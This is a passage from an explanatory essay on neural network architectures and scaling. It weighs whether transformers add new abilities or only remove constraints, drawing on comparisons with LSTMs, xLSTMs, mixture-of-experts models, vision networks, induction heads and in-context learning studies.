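Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, including LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, found otherwise in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025). The xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM. Its large version drops the LSTM's nonlinear update so that training can run in parallel, and stores information in a table of key-value products, much as linear attention does. It has no attention layers, but like a transformer, it alternates feed-forward layers with layers that combine information across positions.

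To compare xLSTMs with transformers, researchers trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² operations per run. The smallest run used more than ten times the compute of Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM. At every compute budget, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer.

The difference comes mostly from how much compute each design needs. At a given compute budget, the best xLSTM was larger than the best transformer. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against model size, the best models of both kinds fell close to a single line. This suggests that a parameter contributed about as much in either design, and that the xLSTM could have more parameters because it used less compute to combine information across positions.

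By Droppo and Elibol's count, a transformer layer of width u with a context of n tokens needs about 12u² multiplications per token for its weights and 2nu for comparing positions. With the 8,192 tokens that Beck and colleagues mostly used, these comparisons take 57% of the total at a width of 1,024 and 25% at 4,096. The part of the xLSTM's advantage that comes from avoiding them should therefore shrink as models get wider, if the context stays the same. It grows with longer contexts. Consistent with this, Beck and colleagues found that the best transformer for a given compute budget gets smaller as the context gets longer, while the best xLSTM stays about the same size.

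The comparison somewhat favors the xLSTM. The xLSTM's developers ran it, and they trained both architectures with a recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM. The transformer was a standard Llama-2 design with full attention in every layer. Average loss is also a poor measure of exact recall, the weakness of every fixed-size memory.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that recurrence itself causes a shallow slope. It resembles the test proposed earlier, in which someone removes the suspected obstacle without using attention and the older family of models catches up. But it can't show which obstacle mattered, because the xLSTM differs from a 2016 LSTM in its memory, depth, normalization and ability to train in parallel.

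### Mixture-of-experts models

The transformer has since gained at least one improvement whose benefit may depend on scale. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many alternative layers, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have far more weights without doing more arithmetic per token. Gundlach and colleagues took a twofold gain from other studies and treated it as constant across scales.

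*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) finds that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary ("dense") transformers grows with scale, if both use the best combination of size, data and number of experts. An earlier study by Clark and colleagues predicted that this advantage would disappear in very large models. But the study kept the amount of training data fixed, so its largest models were badly undertrained, and undertraining hurts models with many experts more.

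*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) derives a formula that predicts the gain, given the compute budget, the share of weights in use and the size of the experts. At 10²² operations, the predicted gain is more than 7. To test this, the researchers trained a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. After training on the same trillion tokens, the first model had a slightly lower loss and had used about a seventh of the compute. This confirms the size of the gain at one scale, but a single pair of models can't show that the gain grows with compute.

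*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organization Forethought in August 2026, argues from these two studies that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much progress depends on scale. If the gain at 2023 compute were 7 instead of 2, multiplication would raise their total from 3,360 to about 12,000. But Forethought takes a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ operations from the older study and 7 at 10²² from the newer one, so the two studies agree on the direction but not the amount. Theory doesn't settle the question either. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which extra experts mainly change the constants of the curve, not its exponents.

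### What a changed exponent is worth to each view

A shallower slope for the LSTM is compatible with the view that the transformer only removes constraints. The LSTM's loss still falls smoothly with compute, and in the published fits it approaches the same limit as the transformer's. The curves therefore give no evidence of a loss above that limit that the LSTM can't reach. The xLSTM also suggests that engineers could have fixed the slope without inventing the transformer.

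The added-power view is about realistic resources, and the fitted curves support it there. Forethought puts current training runs at 10²⁶ operations. On the fitted curves, a one-layer LSTM trained with that much compute would only match a transformer trained with 2 × 10²² to 5 × 10²² operations, which is between a seventh and a fourteenth of what GPT-3 used in 2020. These figures could be wrong by a large factor, but the LSTM would have to be much better than measured to match GPT-3's loss.

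A difference in exponent may also reflect a difference in what the models can compute. Merrill and colleagues found that their hybrids of attention and recurrence scaled more efficiently than transformers, mainly in their use of data. They start from the theory that language modeling consists of many separate tasks, which a model learns one after another as it grows. A more expressive architecture can learn more of these tasks, so its loss should fall faster. On this account, added power and saved compute are two measures of the same effect. But the theory is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why the negative factors in the recurrent layers made so little difference to scaling.

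## Data and architecture in past efficiency gains

Loss measured on a fixed collection of text can't show the benefit of choosing better training text. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on ordinary web text, so their experiments don't measure this benefit.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Forecasters usually attribute any progress that compute doesn't explain to algorithms. Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 models have practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but perform far better. He attributes the difference to Qwen3's training text, which includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions aimed at the skills that tests measure. He expects Llama 2 to know more about obscure forum posts from 2008, which tests don't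 cover. He says he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence.

According to Epoch AI's newsletter, synthetic data and distillation are the strongest part of his case. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, and took about 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT. But the newsletter also expresses doubt that data explains everything, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

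As a test, Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. An experiment published in September 2026 did almost exactly that.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimizer, the starting weights and the learning-rate schedule. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is much larger and more carefully filtered.

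They trained combinations of these at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, and looked for the best model size at each budget. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and texts of 2,048 tokens. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

At 10¹⁹ operations, changing from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while changing the recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

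The experimenters also tested all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. A sum of one number for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variance in scores, so a better recipe added roughly the same number of points whatever the dataset. The other 12% includes random noise, since they ran each combination only once. They conclude that gains from recipes and gains from datasets are mostly independent.

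The experimenters report that changing both the recipe and the dataset gave a joint gain in compute of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. If the separate gains were independent, the joint gain should be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they multiplied the gains from separate parts of the transformer.

All seven recipes are transformers, so the experiment doesn't measure the efficiency gained by moving from LSTMs to transformers. The curves of Gundlach and colleagues put that gain at more than a hundredfold at 10¹⁹ operations. Their figure is an extrapolation and is based on loss instead of test scores, so it can't be compared directly with the 12.0. Still, it suggests that data may have mattered more than architecture in the experiment only because the largest change in architecture had already happened.

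The choice of test also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile scored much lower on OLMES than models trained on OpenWebText, an older dataset. The Pile includes medical papers, patents, court opinions and computer code, which probably help little with questions in everyday English. The order might have been different on a programming test. The NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2 at the largest budget but had a lower loss on a collection of educational web pages.

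Tuning is another source of error. The experimenters searched mainly for the best learning rate, and they say the true uncertainty in the recipe gains is larger than their error bars. For OLMo-2, they could use settings its developers had published for small models, which may have given it an advantage over older recipes.

### Saving compute and making it usable

The experimenters think model research mattered more for making larger amounts of compute usable than for saving compute. As models, texts and computer clusters grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to be practical. They credit model research with easing these problems, and cite mixture-of-experts models, sparse attention, more stable normalization and FlashAttention as examples.

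This is the constraint view applied to the years after 2017. It would explain how so much valuable research could produce only a 3.7-fold saving in a small experiment. But the experiment doesn't test this explanation, because even the oldest recipe worked at every budget. Testing it would require training the old recipes at a scale where they might fail.

One hint that they would is that the experiment's version of the GPT-3 recipe had sudden spikes in its gradients when trained on the Pile. But OpenAI had trained the real GPT-3 with about 30,000 times as much compute as the experiment's largest run, so a transformer of that period could already use a great deal of compute. The explanation is more convincing for later models, which train on longer texts and use more chips. Mixture-of-experts models are an odd example, since their measured benefit is mostly that they need less compute, about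 a seventh as much in the comparison described earlier.

If the interpretation is right, the gain from newer recipes should grow with scale and become undefined where the old recipe fails completely. Gundlach and colleagues found that refinements since 2017 barely changed the slope, but their models were too small for these failures to occur.

The gain from data may instead shrink as models grow. The experimenters suspect that mediocre text harms small models more because they have less capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so training a large model would mean repeating the same pages dozens of times. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is therefore a poor guide to the largest models.

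### Why GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) divides progress into five kinds. Byrnes stresses that he isn't an expert on language models and wrote the essay quickly.

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | architecture, optimizer, tokenizer | the transformer, then perhaps 10-fold since 2018 |
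| Longer context | forms of attention that store less per token | very important, but no figure |
| Hardware optimization | FlashAttention, coarser rounding of numbers | substantial, but with a ceiling |
| Data | expert-written, synthetic or filtered text | important, but no figure |
| Changes not about efficiency | human feedback, training to reason, images, tools | none |

The tenfold estimate comes from multiplying a factor of about 3 for mixture-of-experts models, at most 1.5 for the other refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a guess of 2 for tricks they didn't test.

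Byrnes uses these categories to question Amodei's 2025 claim that algorithmic progress was probably worth about fourfold a year. Amodei described each innovation as a multiplier on compute. With a twofold improvement, for example, a coding result that had cost $10 million would cost $5 million, and a better result that had cost $100 million would cost $50 million. The proportional saving is the same at every scale, whereas in 2023 he attributed a different slope to LSTMs.

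Byrnes takes the claim to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, and suspects that it counts some progress twice. Suppose a lab buys more chips, and the share of their capacity in use falls from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. If engineers restore the share to 60%, that could be called a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but it is counted twice if the new chips were already counted at 60%. Some commenters replied that Amodei was describing only the current rate, but Byrnes doubts that progress was much slower in earlier years.

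As a check on his categories, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 Google chips for a week, which at $8 per chip-hour cost about $43,000. Training nanochat takes three hours on eight H100s and costs $73. That is about 600 times cheaper, which Byrnes breaks down as follows:

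| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Epoch AI's trend of 30% a year, over seven years |
| Learning algorithm | 5 | guess |
| Hardware optimization | 2.5 | guess |
| Better data | 8 | guess |
| Total | 600 | the two training costs |

If the hardware factor is right, the three guesses have to multiply to 100, but the example doesn't determine how to divide that number among them. As a rough check, the later experiment's separate gains of 3.7 for recipes and 12.0 for data would leave 2.3 for hardware optimization, close to Byrnes's guess, but its joint gain of 15 would leave 6.7. The tests and datasets also differed, so the example is compatible with his breakdown but doesn't confirm it.

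Commenters also questioned the categories. A small model trained with human feedback or reinforcement learning can match a larger one without it, so one could express the benefit of this training as a reduction in compute. Synthetic data is produced by an algorithm, and the practice problems used in reinforcement learning would be useless without that method.

Even with two finished models, it can be hard to tell why one needed less compute. One commenter cited Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, as evidence of a large algorithmic gain because it needed about a tenth as much compute as two public model families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Byrnes replied that Gopher's dataset had about 20 times as much text from books. Ruling out either explanation would require using one model's training recipe on the other's data.

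### Image recognition since AlexNet

The effects of data and architecture are easier to separate in image recognition, because researchers trained many networks on the same ImageNet images. Better data can't explain the differences between those networks.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked how much training compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the convolutional network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning in 2012. AlexNet's accuracy was 79.1% with five guesses per image. By 2019, EfficientNet could match it with 44 times less compute, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the images and used half as much arithmetic per pass. The compute required had halved every 16 months. Hardware improvement at the rate of Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

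Hernandez and Brown credit sparser connections, batch normalization, residual connections, automated searches for better architectures, and more suitable network sizes for the efficiency gain. So architectural changes other than the transformer produced much of the gain. Some of these changes also made training easier. When Hernandez and Brown removed batch normalization from ShuffleNet, one of the later networks, they couldn't get it to learn, though they suspected that carefully chosen starting weights would have solved the problem.

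The 44-fold figure depends on small choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the learning rate fell during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of the later networks by a factor of two to four.

They also estimated that the transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 LSTM system, and nine times less than GNMT, to reach the same translation quality.

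Hernandez and Brown argue that such figures probably underestimate progress, because the measurement starts only when some system first reaches the target. The 44-fold gain leaves out whatever AlexNet contributed, and earlier image systems might have needed enormous amounts of compute to match it. They guess that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute.

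This is a good argument for the added-power view, because the gain may be hardest to measure for the method that first makes an ability practical. But the argument doesn't include a measurement of the missing gain, and even a very large gain could come from removing an obstacle.

Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the target accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a formula to the published results of image networks. They estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. But when they used Hernandez and Brown's method, the halving time was 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% and 0.67 months for 88%. Older networks can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one.

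Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the credit for improvements among algorithms, compute and the number of training images. Each factor's share depends on the order in which the factors change, so they averaged the shares over every possible order. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a large vision transformer, algorithms account for 41.6% of the improvement, compute for 43.6% and data for 14.8%.

The formula includes only a network's year, compute and number of training images, so "algorithms" here doesn't mean architecture. The formula would predict the same accuracy for a convolutional network and a transformer if all three were the same.

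### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them like the tokens of a text. By 2023, many researchers believed that such models made better use of very large datasets than convolutional networks did. Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), using NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from the time of the first vision transformers. They left the architecture unchanged, trained the networks on about 4 billion labeled images, and then trained them further on ImageNet. The table compares the best NFNet with published results for transformers.

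| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | First training stage (TPU-v4 core-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

A change to the ImageNet stage raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. The NFNet's small advantage in training time depends on the chip, however, so the result is best described as a tie. Smith and colleagues had optimized NFNets for Google's TPU-v4. On the older TPU-v3, they estimate that the same NFNet would take about 250,000 core-hours (the paper says 250, evidently by mistake), compared with 210,000 for ViT-g/14 and 230,000 for SoViT.

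*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had reported a similar result the year before, with a purely convolutional network that competed well with leading vision transformers. Many of the network's design choices had been known for years, but nobody had tested them together.

Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, which a footnote defines as one that is expressive enough and has stable gradients. Their conclusion is close to the constraint view, but it doesn't settle the harder cases, where a model may not meet this definition. For example, a standard LSTM may not be expressive enough to copy a long text, even with stable gradients.

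The tie also can't be carried over to language. Convolution has the right symmetry for images, in Amodei's sense of the term, but in text a word may depend on another thousands of tokens earlier. Tay and colleagues found that language models scaled worse with convolution in place of attention.

Vision transformers have less of this symmetry built in, and they seem to perform worse as a result when data or compute is scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Karpathy in which a tiny vision transformer performed poorly with the same compute as a convolutional network from 1989. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) compares a convolutional network and a vision transformer trained from scratch on pictures of animal faces, where the correct probabilities are known. As the number of images rose from 100 to 40,000, the convolutional network's distance from those probabilities fell from 0.160 to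 0.026, while the transformer's fell only from 0.131 to 0.117. Amodei had said that an architecture with the wrong symmetries either fails or is very inefficient. The large-scale results suggest that vision transformers are inefficient, but that enough data can overcome this.

More recent comparisons don't show that one architecture is better overall. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tests whether models can recognize objects from fragments of their outlines. Among models trained only on the standard ImageNet dataset, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and vision transformers 31.2%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

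Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, trained a convolutional network and a transformer on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans. The convolutional network was better at outlining organs and tumors, which requires precise locations. The transformer was better at finding similar scans and writing reports, which depend more on the image as a whole. It also had the best average rank in classifying scans, though its lead was within the margin of error.

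When Harsy and colleagues increased model size and compute, their transformers improved a great deal, but their convolutional networks showed no consistent benefit. This conflicts with the steady improvement that Smith and colleagues found, perhaps because Harsy and colleagues trained their networks to fill in hidden parts of scans instead of predicting labels. The final transformer used about 12,500 GPU-hours, while the final convolutional network, which hadn't benefited from larger batches, used 500. The transformer's better results on whole-image tasks therefore don't show that it would do better with equal compute.

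## Whether abilities come with the architecture or with lower loss

Each architecture was better at some tasks on medical scans and worse at others. Researchers usually compare language models by a single number, the loss, which could hide such differences.

One way to test the two views is to train an LSTM and a transformer on the same text until their losses are equal, giving the LSTM as much extra compute as it needs. If the LSTM was only slower to benefit from data and compute, the two models should have similar abilities. If attention supplies abilities of its own, the transformer should have some that the LSTM lacks.

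The test has to measure ability separately from loss, because loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and one model gives the right token a probability of 90% there while the other gives it 1%. The losses at that token differ by ln(0.9/0.01), or 4.5, but the average losses differ by only 0.0045. A tiny advantage on common words could cancel out that difference. Amodei raised a related worry with Patel, that the tokens that matter most for high-level programming may be so rare that next-word prediction mainly trains the model on other things, though he didn't expect this to stop progress.

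Tests of ability can also exaggerate the difference between two models. Amodei said that a model's success at addition sometimes rises suddenly, but that its probability of giving the right answer may have climbed from one in a million to one in a thousand long before. Two models at different points in this climb would both score about zero on a test that counts only correct answers, and a gap would suddenly appear once one of them improved enough.

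### What LSTMs learned from prediction

Some abilities that people associate with transformers appeared in LSTMs first. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a one-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read one byte at a time, usually a single letter, and was trained only to predict the next byte.

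They then ran the trained network on film reviews and fitted a simple classifier to its final state. The classifier correctly labelled 91.8% of sentences from a standard test as positive or negative. The previous record was 90.2%, from a combination of 30 models. Nearly all the information about sentiment was in one of the network's 4,096 units. Using that unit alone, they could classify 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all the units. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text, the network produced praise or complaints respectively, although some of the complaints included positive sentences.

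The LSTM had learned to track sentiment, an abstract property of text, because knowing it helps predict what comes next. This supports the view that architectures only remove constraints, but sentiment is an easy case for an LSTM because it takes up very little memory and changes slowly over a review.

The network did less well on Yelp's reviews of businesses. A ten-thousandfold increase in labeled examples raised accuracy by only a little over one percentage point. With all 598,000 examples, it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a classifier that used only the presence of common short phrases. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network had learned about products but not about topics such as hospitality and location, and that it relied mostly on the last few sentences of long reviews. The first problem comes from the training data, while the second resembles the loss of distant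 detail that Khandelwal and colleagues measured in other LSTMs.

A year later, LSTMs provided features for a much wider range of tasks. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced ELMo, which has one LSTM language model that reads forward and another that reads backward. They trained both on about 30 million sentences and added the models' internal vectors to existing systems for six tasks, setting a new record on each. For example, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8 for question answering, and from 67.2 to 70.4 for working out which expressions refer to the same thing. Language-model training was therefore producing general-purpose abilities before GPT-1.

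### Two comparisons from 2018

Later that year, much the same team came close to running the equal-loss test. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) compared ELMo's LSTMs with a transformer and a gated convolutional network, all trained on the same collection of news sentences. The team aimed for models with about equal perplexity, then froze the weights and used the models' vectors as features for four tasks.

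| Source of the vectors | Perplexity | Inference between sentences | Who did what to whom | Parsing | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 4 layers | 37.5 | 80.1 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
| LSTM, 2 layers | 39.7 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 40.7 | 79.4 | 84.1 | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| Gated convolution, 16 layers | 44.5 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| Fixed word vectors | none | 77.0 | 81.4 | 91.8 | 89.9 |

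The two-layer LSTM and the transformer differ by about 0.025 in loss and by at most 0.6 points on any task, with the LSTM slightly ahead. This is what the constraint view predicts. But the transformer's layers had half as many weights as the LSTM's and ran three to five times as fast, although the LSTM's code was less optimized.

The set-up favored the LSTM in two ways. All four task systems contained their own LSTMs, so they could make up for some of what a set of vectors lacked. The training text consisted of single sentences in shuffled order, so attention had no distant text to use.

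The second point comes from the 2018 GPT-1 paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues instead trained their transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books, in passages of 512 tokens. They then fine-tuned the whole model, training it further on labeled examples of each task. To measure what the transformer contributed, they repeated the procedure with an LSTM. They also trained a transformer on the tasks alone. The table shows the average over eight tasks and five of the individual results.

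| Task | Transformer | LSTM | Transformer without the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tasks | 74.7 | 69.1 | 59.9 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 45.4 | 30.3 | 18.9 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 82.0 | 71.8 | 30.9 |
| Inference between sentences | 81.8 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| Sentiment | 91.3 | 90.5 | 84.0 |
| Recognizing paraphrases | 82.3 | 83.2 | 79.4 |

The LSTM scored 5.6 points lower on average than the transformer and did better only on paraphrases. Without training on the books, the transformer scored 14.8 points lower, so learning to predict text mattered more than the architecture did. But the architecture mattered more for inference between sentences. There, a transformer that had never trained on the books beat an LSTM that had, so better prediction of the books can't explain the difference.

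The LSTM had a single layer of 2,048 units and the transformer had 12 layers, so architecture isn't the only remaining explanation for the 5.6-point difference. Radford and colleagues don't give the LSTM's loss, but it was probably higher than the transformer's. If so, the 5.6 points include the effect of that higher loss as well as anything the architecture adds at equal loss.

Radford and colleagues also tested the models without fine-tuning. To judge the sentiment of a sentence, for example, they added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. The transformer's scores rose steadily as it trained on the books, while the LSTM's varied more. They took this as a sign that the transformer's structure helps it transfer what it learns to new tasks.

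### Induction heads

Researchers have worked out how the transformer's structure produces one ability. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the opening of *Harry Potter* as one of its examples. To simplify a little, if the text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now has "Mrs" again, the head predicts "Dursley".

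1. In an earlier layer, one attention head copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "Dursley" now contains the information that the previous token was "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" sends out a query for positions whose previous token was "Mrs". The key at "Dursley" matches.
3. The head copies the value from that position, which raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

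The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. This is essentially the copying method from Jelassi and colleagues' proof, matching on a single token. It can also make predictions worse. When "Mrs Potter" first appears in the passage, the model predicts it less well than it did before its induction heads formed.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. They measured how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which shows how much a model benefits from the extra context. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. After about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, it rose abruptly to around 0.4 and stayed there in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 is equivalent to giving the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads formed during the same period.

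Transformers with one layer were the exception. They never formed induction heads and gained little from the extra context. The reason is that the key at "Dursley" has to contain information about the token before it, and in the first layer it depends only on "Dursley" itself. Olsson and colleagues therefore let each head mix neighboring keys:

new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

The head learns s, a number between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models also learned to use the extra context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training.

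This change of architecture gives a model an ability it would otherwise never have had, but it adds only one number per head, and adding a second layer has the same effect. A one-layer transformer could already search the text, but its keys lacked the information about the previous word that the search needed. An LSTM has that information, since its state at "Dursley" already reflects the previous word, but it can't search its earlier states. The short convolutions in Mamba and ParaRNN also mix neighboring tokens, so recurrent models can get similar help.

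Induction heads clearly cause much of the benefit from context in small models. When Olsson and colleagues disabled them in small attention-only transformers, almost all of the benefit disappeared. Their evidence for their largest models was only correlational, and they caution that something else developing at the same time might contribute. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the causal evidence to larger models. Disabling the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

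### In-context learning without attention

In-context learning from examples is a more specific ability than predicting better as a text gets longer. It became famous with GPT-3, so people associated it with transformers. Three studies tested whether other architectures have it, and their results seem to conflict.

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) gave models eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth image to label. In most of the training sequences, the ninth character had appeared three times among the eight. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorize the labels or look them up in the sequence. The test used two new characters with randomly assigned labels, so only looking them up would work.

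The transformer learned to look up the labels only if the training data had enough repetition within sequences and many different characters. Chan and colleagues then replaced it with a plain recurrent network or an LSTM of the same depth, width and parameter count. Neither did better than guessing, whatever the training settings.

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Is attention required for ICL?*. They trained 13 architectures, including LSTMs, convolutional networks, Mamba and two transformers, on artificial tasks. In one task, the correct answer to a prompt such as "a, 1, b, 3, c, 2, b" is 3. All 13 architectures learned the easiest version of each task. On the hardest versions, the transformers and some newer designs such as Mamba made the best use of the examples. But when prompts contained many more examples than in training, the transformers'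 performance dropped sharply, while the recurrent networks' held up better.

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, went further and used plain multilayer networks, which have neither attention nor recurrence. These networks take in the whole prompt at once as one long list of numbers. In one task, each prompt contains input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, which changes from prompt to prompt. In a simplified version, a network given the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6) and the input 4 should output 8. With enough training compute, plain networks and transformers both came close to the best possible accuracy. With less compute, the transformers were slightly better at this task, and the plain networks were slightly better at a classification task.

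| Study | Could a model memorize instead? | Older or simpler designs | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | yes | LSTM and plain recurrent network | never better than guessing |
| Lee and colleagues, artificial tasks | no | LSTM and others | all succeed on easy versions |
| Lee and colleagues, Chan's task | yes | LSTM and others | best runs succeed, average runs fail |
| Tong and Pehlevan | no, in the main tests | plain multilayer networks | about equal to transformers |

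Much of the conflict comes from whether a model can solve the training task by memorizing instead of learning from the examples in the prompt. If every prompt has a new rule, memorizing is useless, and training pushes any network toward learning from the examples. In Chan and colleagues' task, both methods work during training, so the result also depends on which one a network tends to learn. When Tong and Pehlevan used a limited set of rules, all their networks memorized the rules if there were only a few. As the number of rules grew, all of them switched to learning from the prompt, although transformers switched a little sooner than plain networks.

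But this preference can't fully explain why Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks failed. The transformer was also better at memorizing labels, so the recurrent networks hadn't simply learned to memorize instead. They may have trained badly in general. The standard transformer had 12 layers, and a recurrent network matched to it would be far deeper than the two- and four-layer LSTMs in ELMo.

Tuning also matters. Lee and colleagues repeated Chan and colleagues' task with more than 1,500 training runs and varied the number of layers. The best runs of the LSTM and the other recurrent networks did learn to use the examples, but most runs failed. Lee and colleagues attribute the successes to luck in their search for settings. Even RetNet, a modern design related to linear attention that had done well on the other tasks, succeeded in only 2 of 108 runs.

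Recurrent networks can learn in context, but training produces this ability in them much less reliably than in transformers. The difference is in the results of training, not in what the networks can compute. It gives the transformer a large practical advantage, because nobody can afford hundreds of full-sized training runs to find one that works.

All of these tasks are also small, and Tong and Pehlevan say it remains unclear how the plain networks would compare with transformers on real tasks at scale. The plain networks failed completely on the linear-rule task when the prompt had more than 26 examples, but an MLP-Mixer, a variant that applies the same small network across positions, had no trouble with longer prompts. Lee and colleagues also trained language models with about 33 million parameters on simple children's stories and tested them with prompts in ordinary English. More examples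 soon stopped helping, and most of the models couldn't adapt when the prompt swapped the words "happy" and "sad". Lee and colleagues suspect that the examples had mostly shown the models which two words to choose between.

### Whether loss predicts ability

The equal-loss test assumes that models with the same loss usually have the same abilities, so a difference in abilities at equal loss would point to the architecture. Du, Zeng and colleagues supported this assumption in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained transformers of different sizes on the same text and tested them at many points in training. At equal loss, small and large models had about the same scores. On some tests, including MMLU exam questions, scores stayed near the level of random guessing until the loss fell below roughly 2.2, and then improved.

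The results from Du and colleagues suggest that scale gives a model new abilities mainly by lowering its loss. All their models used the same architecture, tokenizer and collection of text, so the results don't show that changing the architecture works the same way.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues had found a weaker link between loss and abilities in *Scale Efficiently* (2021), which varied the shape of Google's T5 transformers. Loss in the first stage of training depended mainly on size, but scores after fine-tuning also depended on shape. Deep, narrow models did well for the compute they used, and some matched the standard version despite having half as many parameters. So even a change in proportions can affect abilities in a way that can't be seen in the loss.

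Liu, Xie and colleagues demonstrated the problem more directly in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). They trained several models on simplified languages, where the lowest possible loss is known, until the models reached it. The models still performed differently on later tasks. Larger models did better, as did models that were trained further after the loss had stopped falling, and performance also depended on the training algorithm. The better models tended to have flatter solutions, meaning that small changes to their weights had little effect on the loss.

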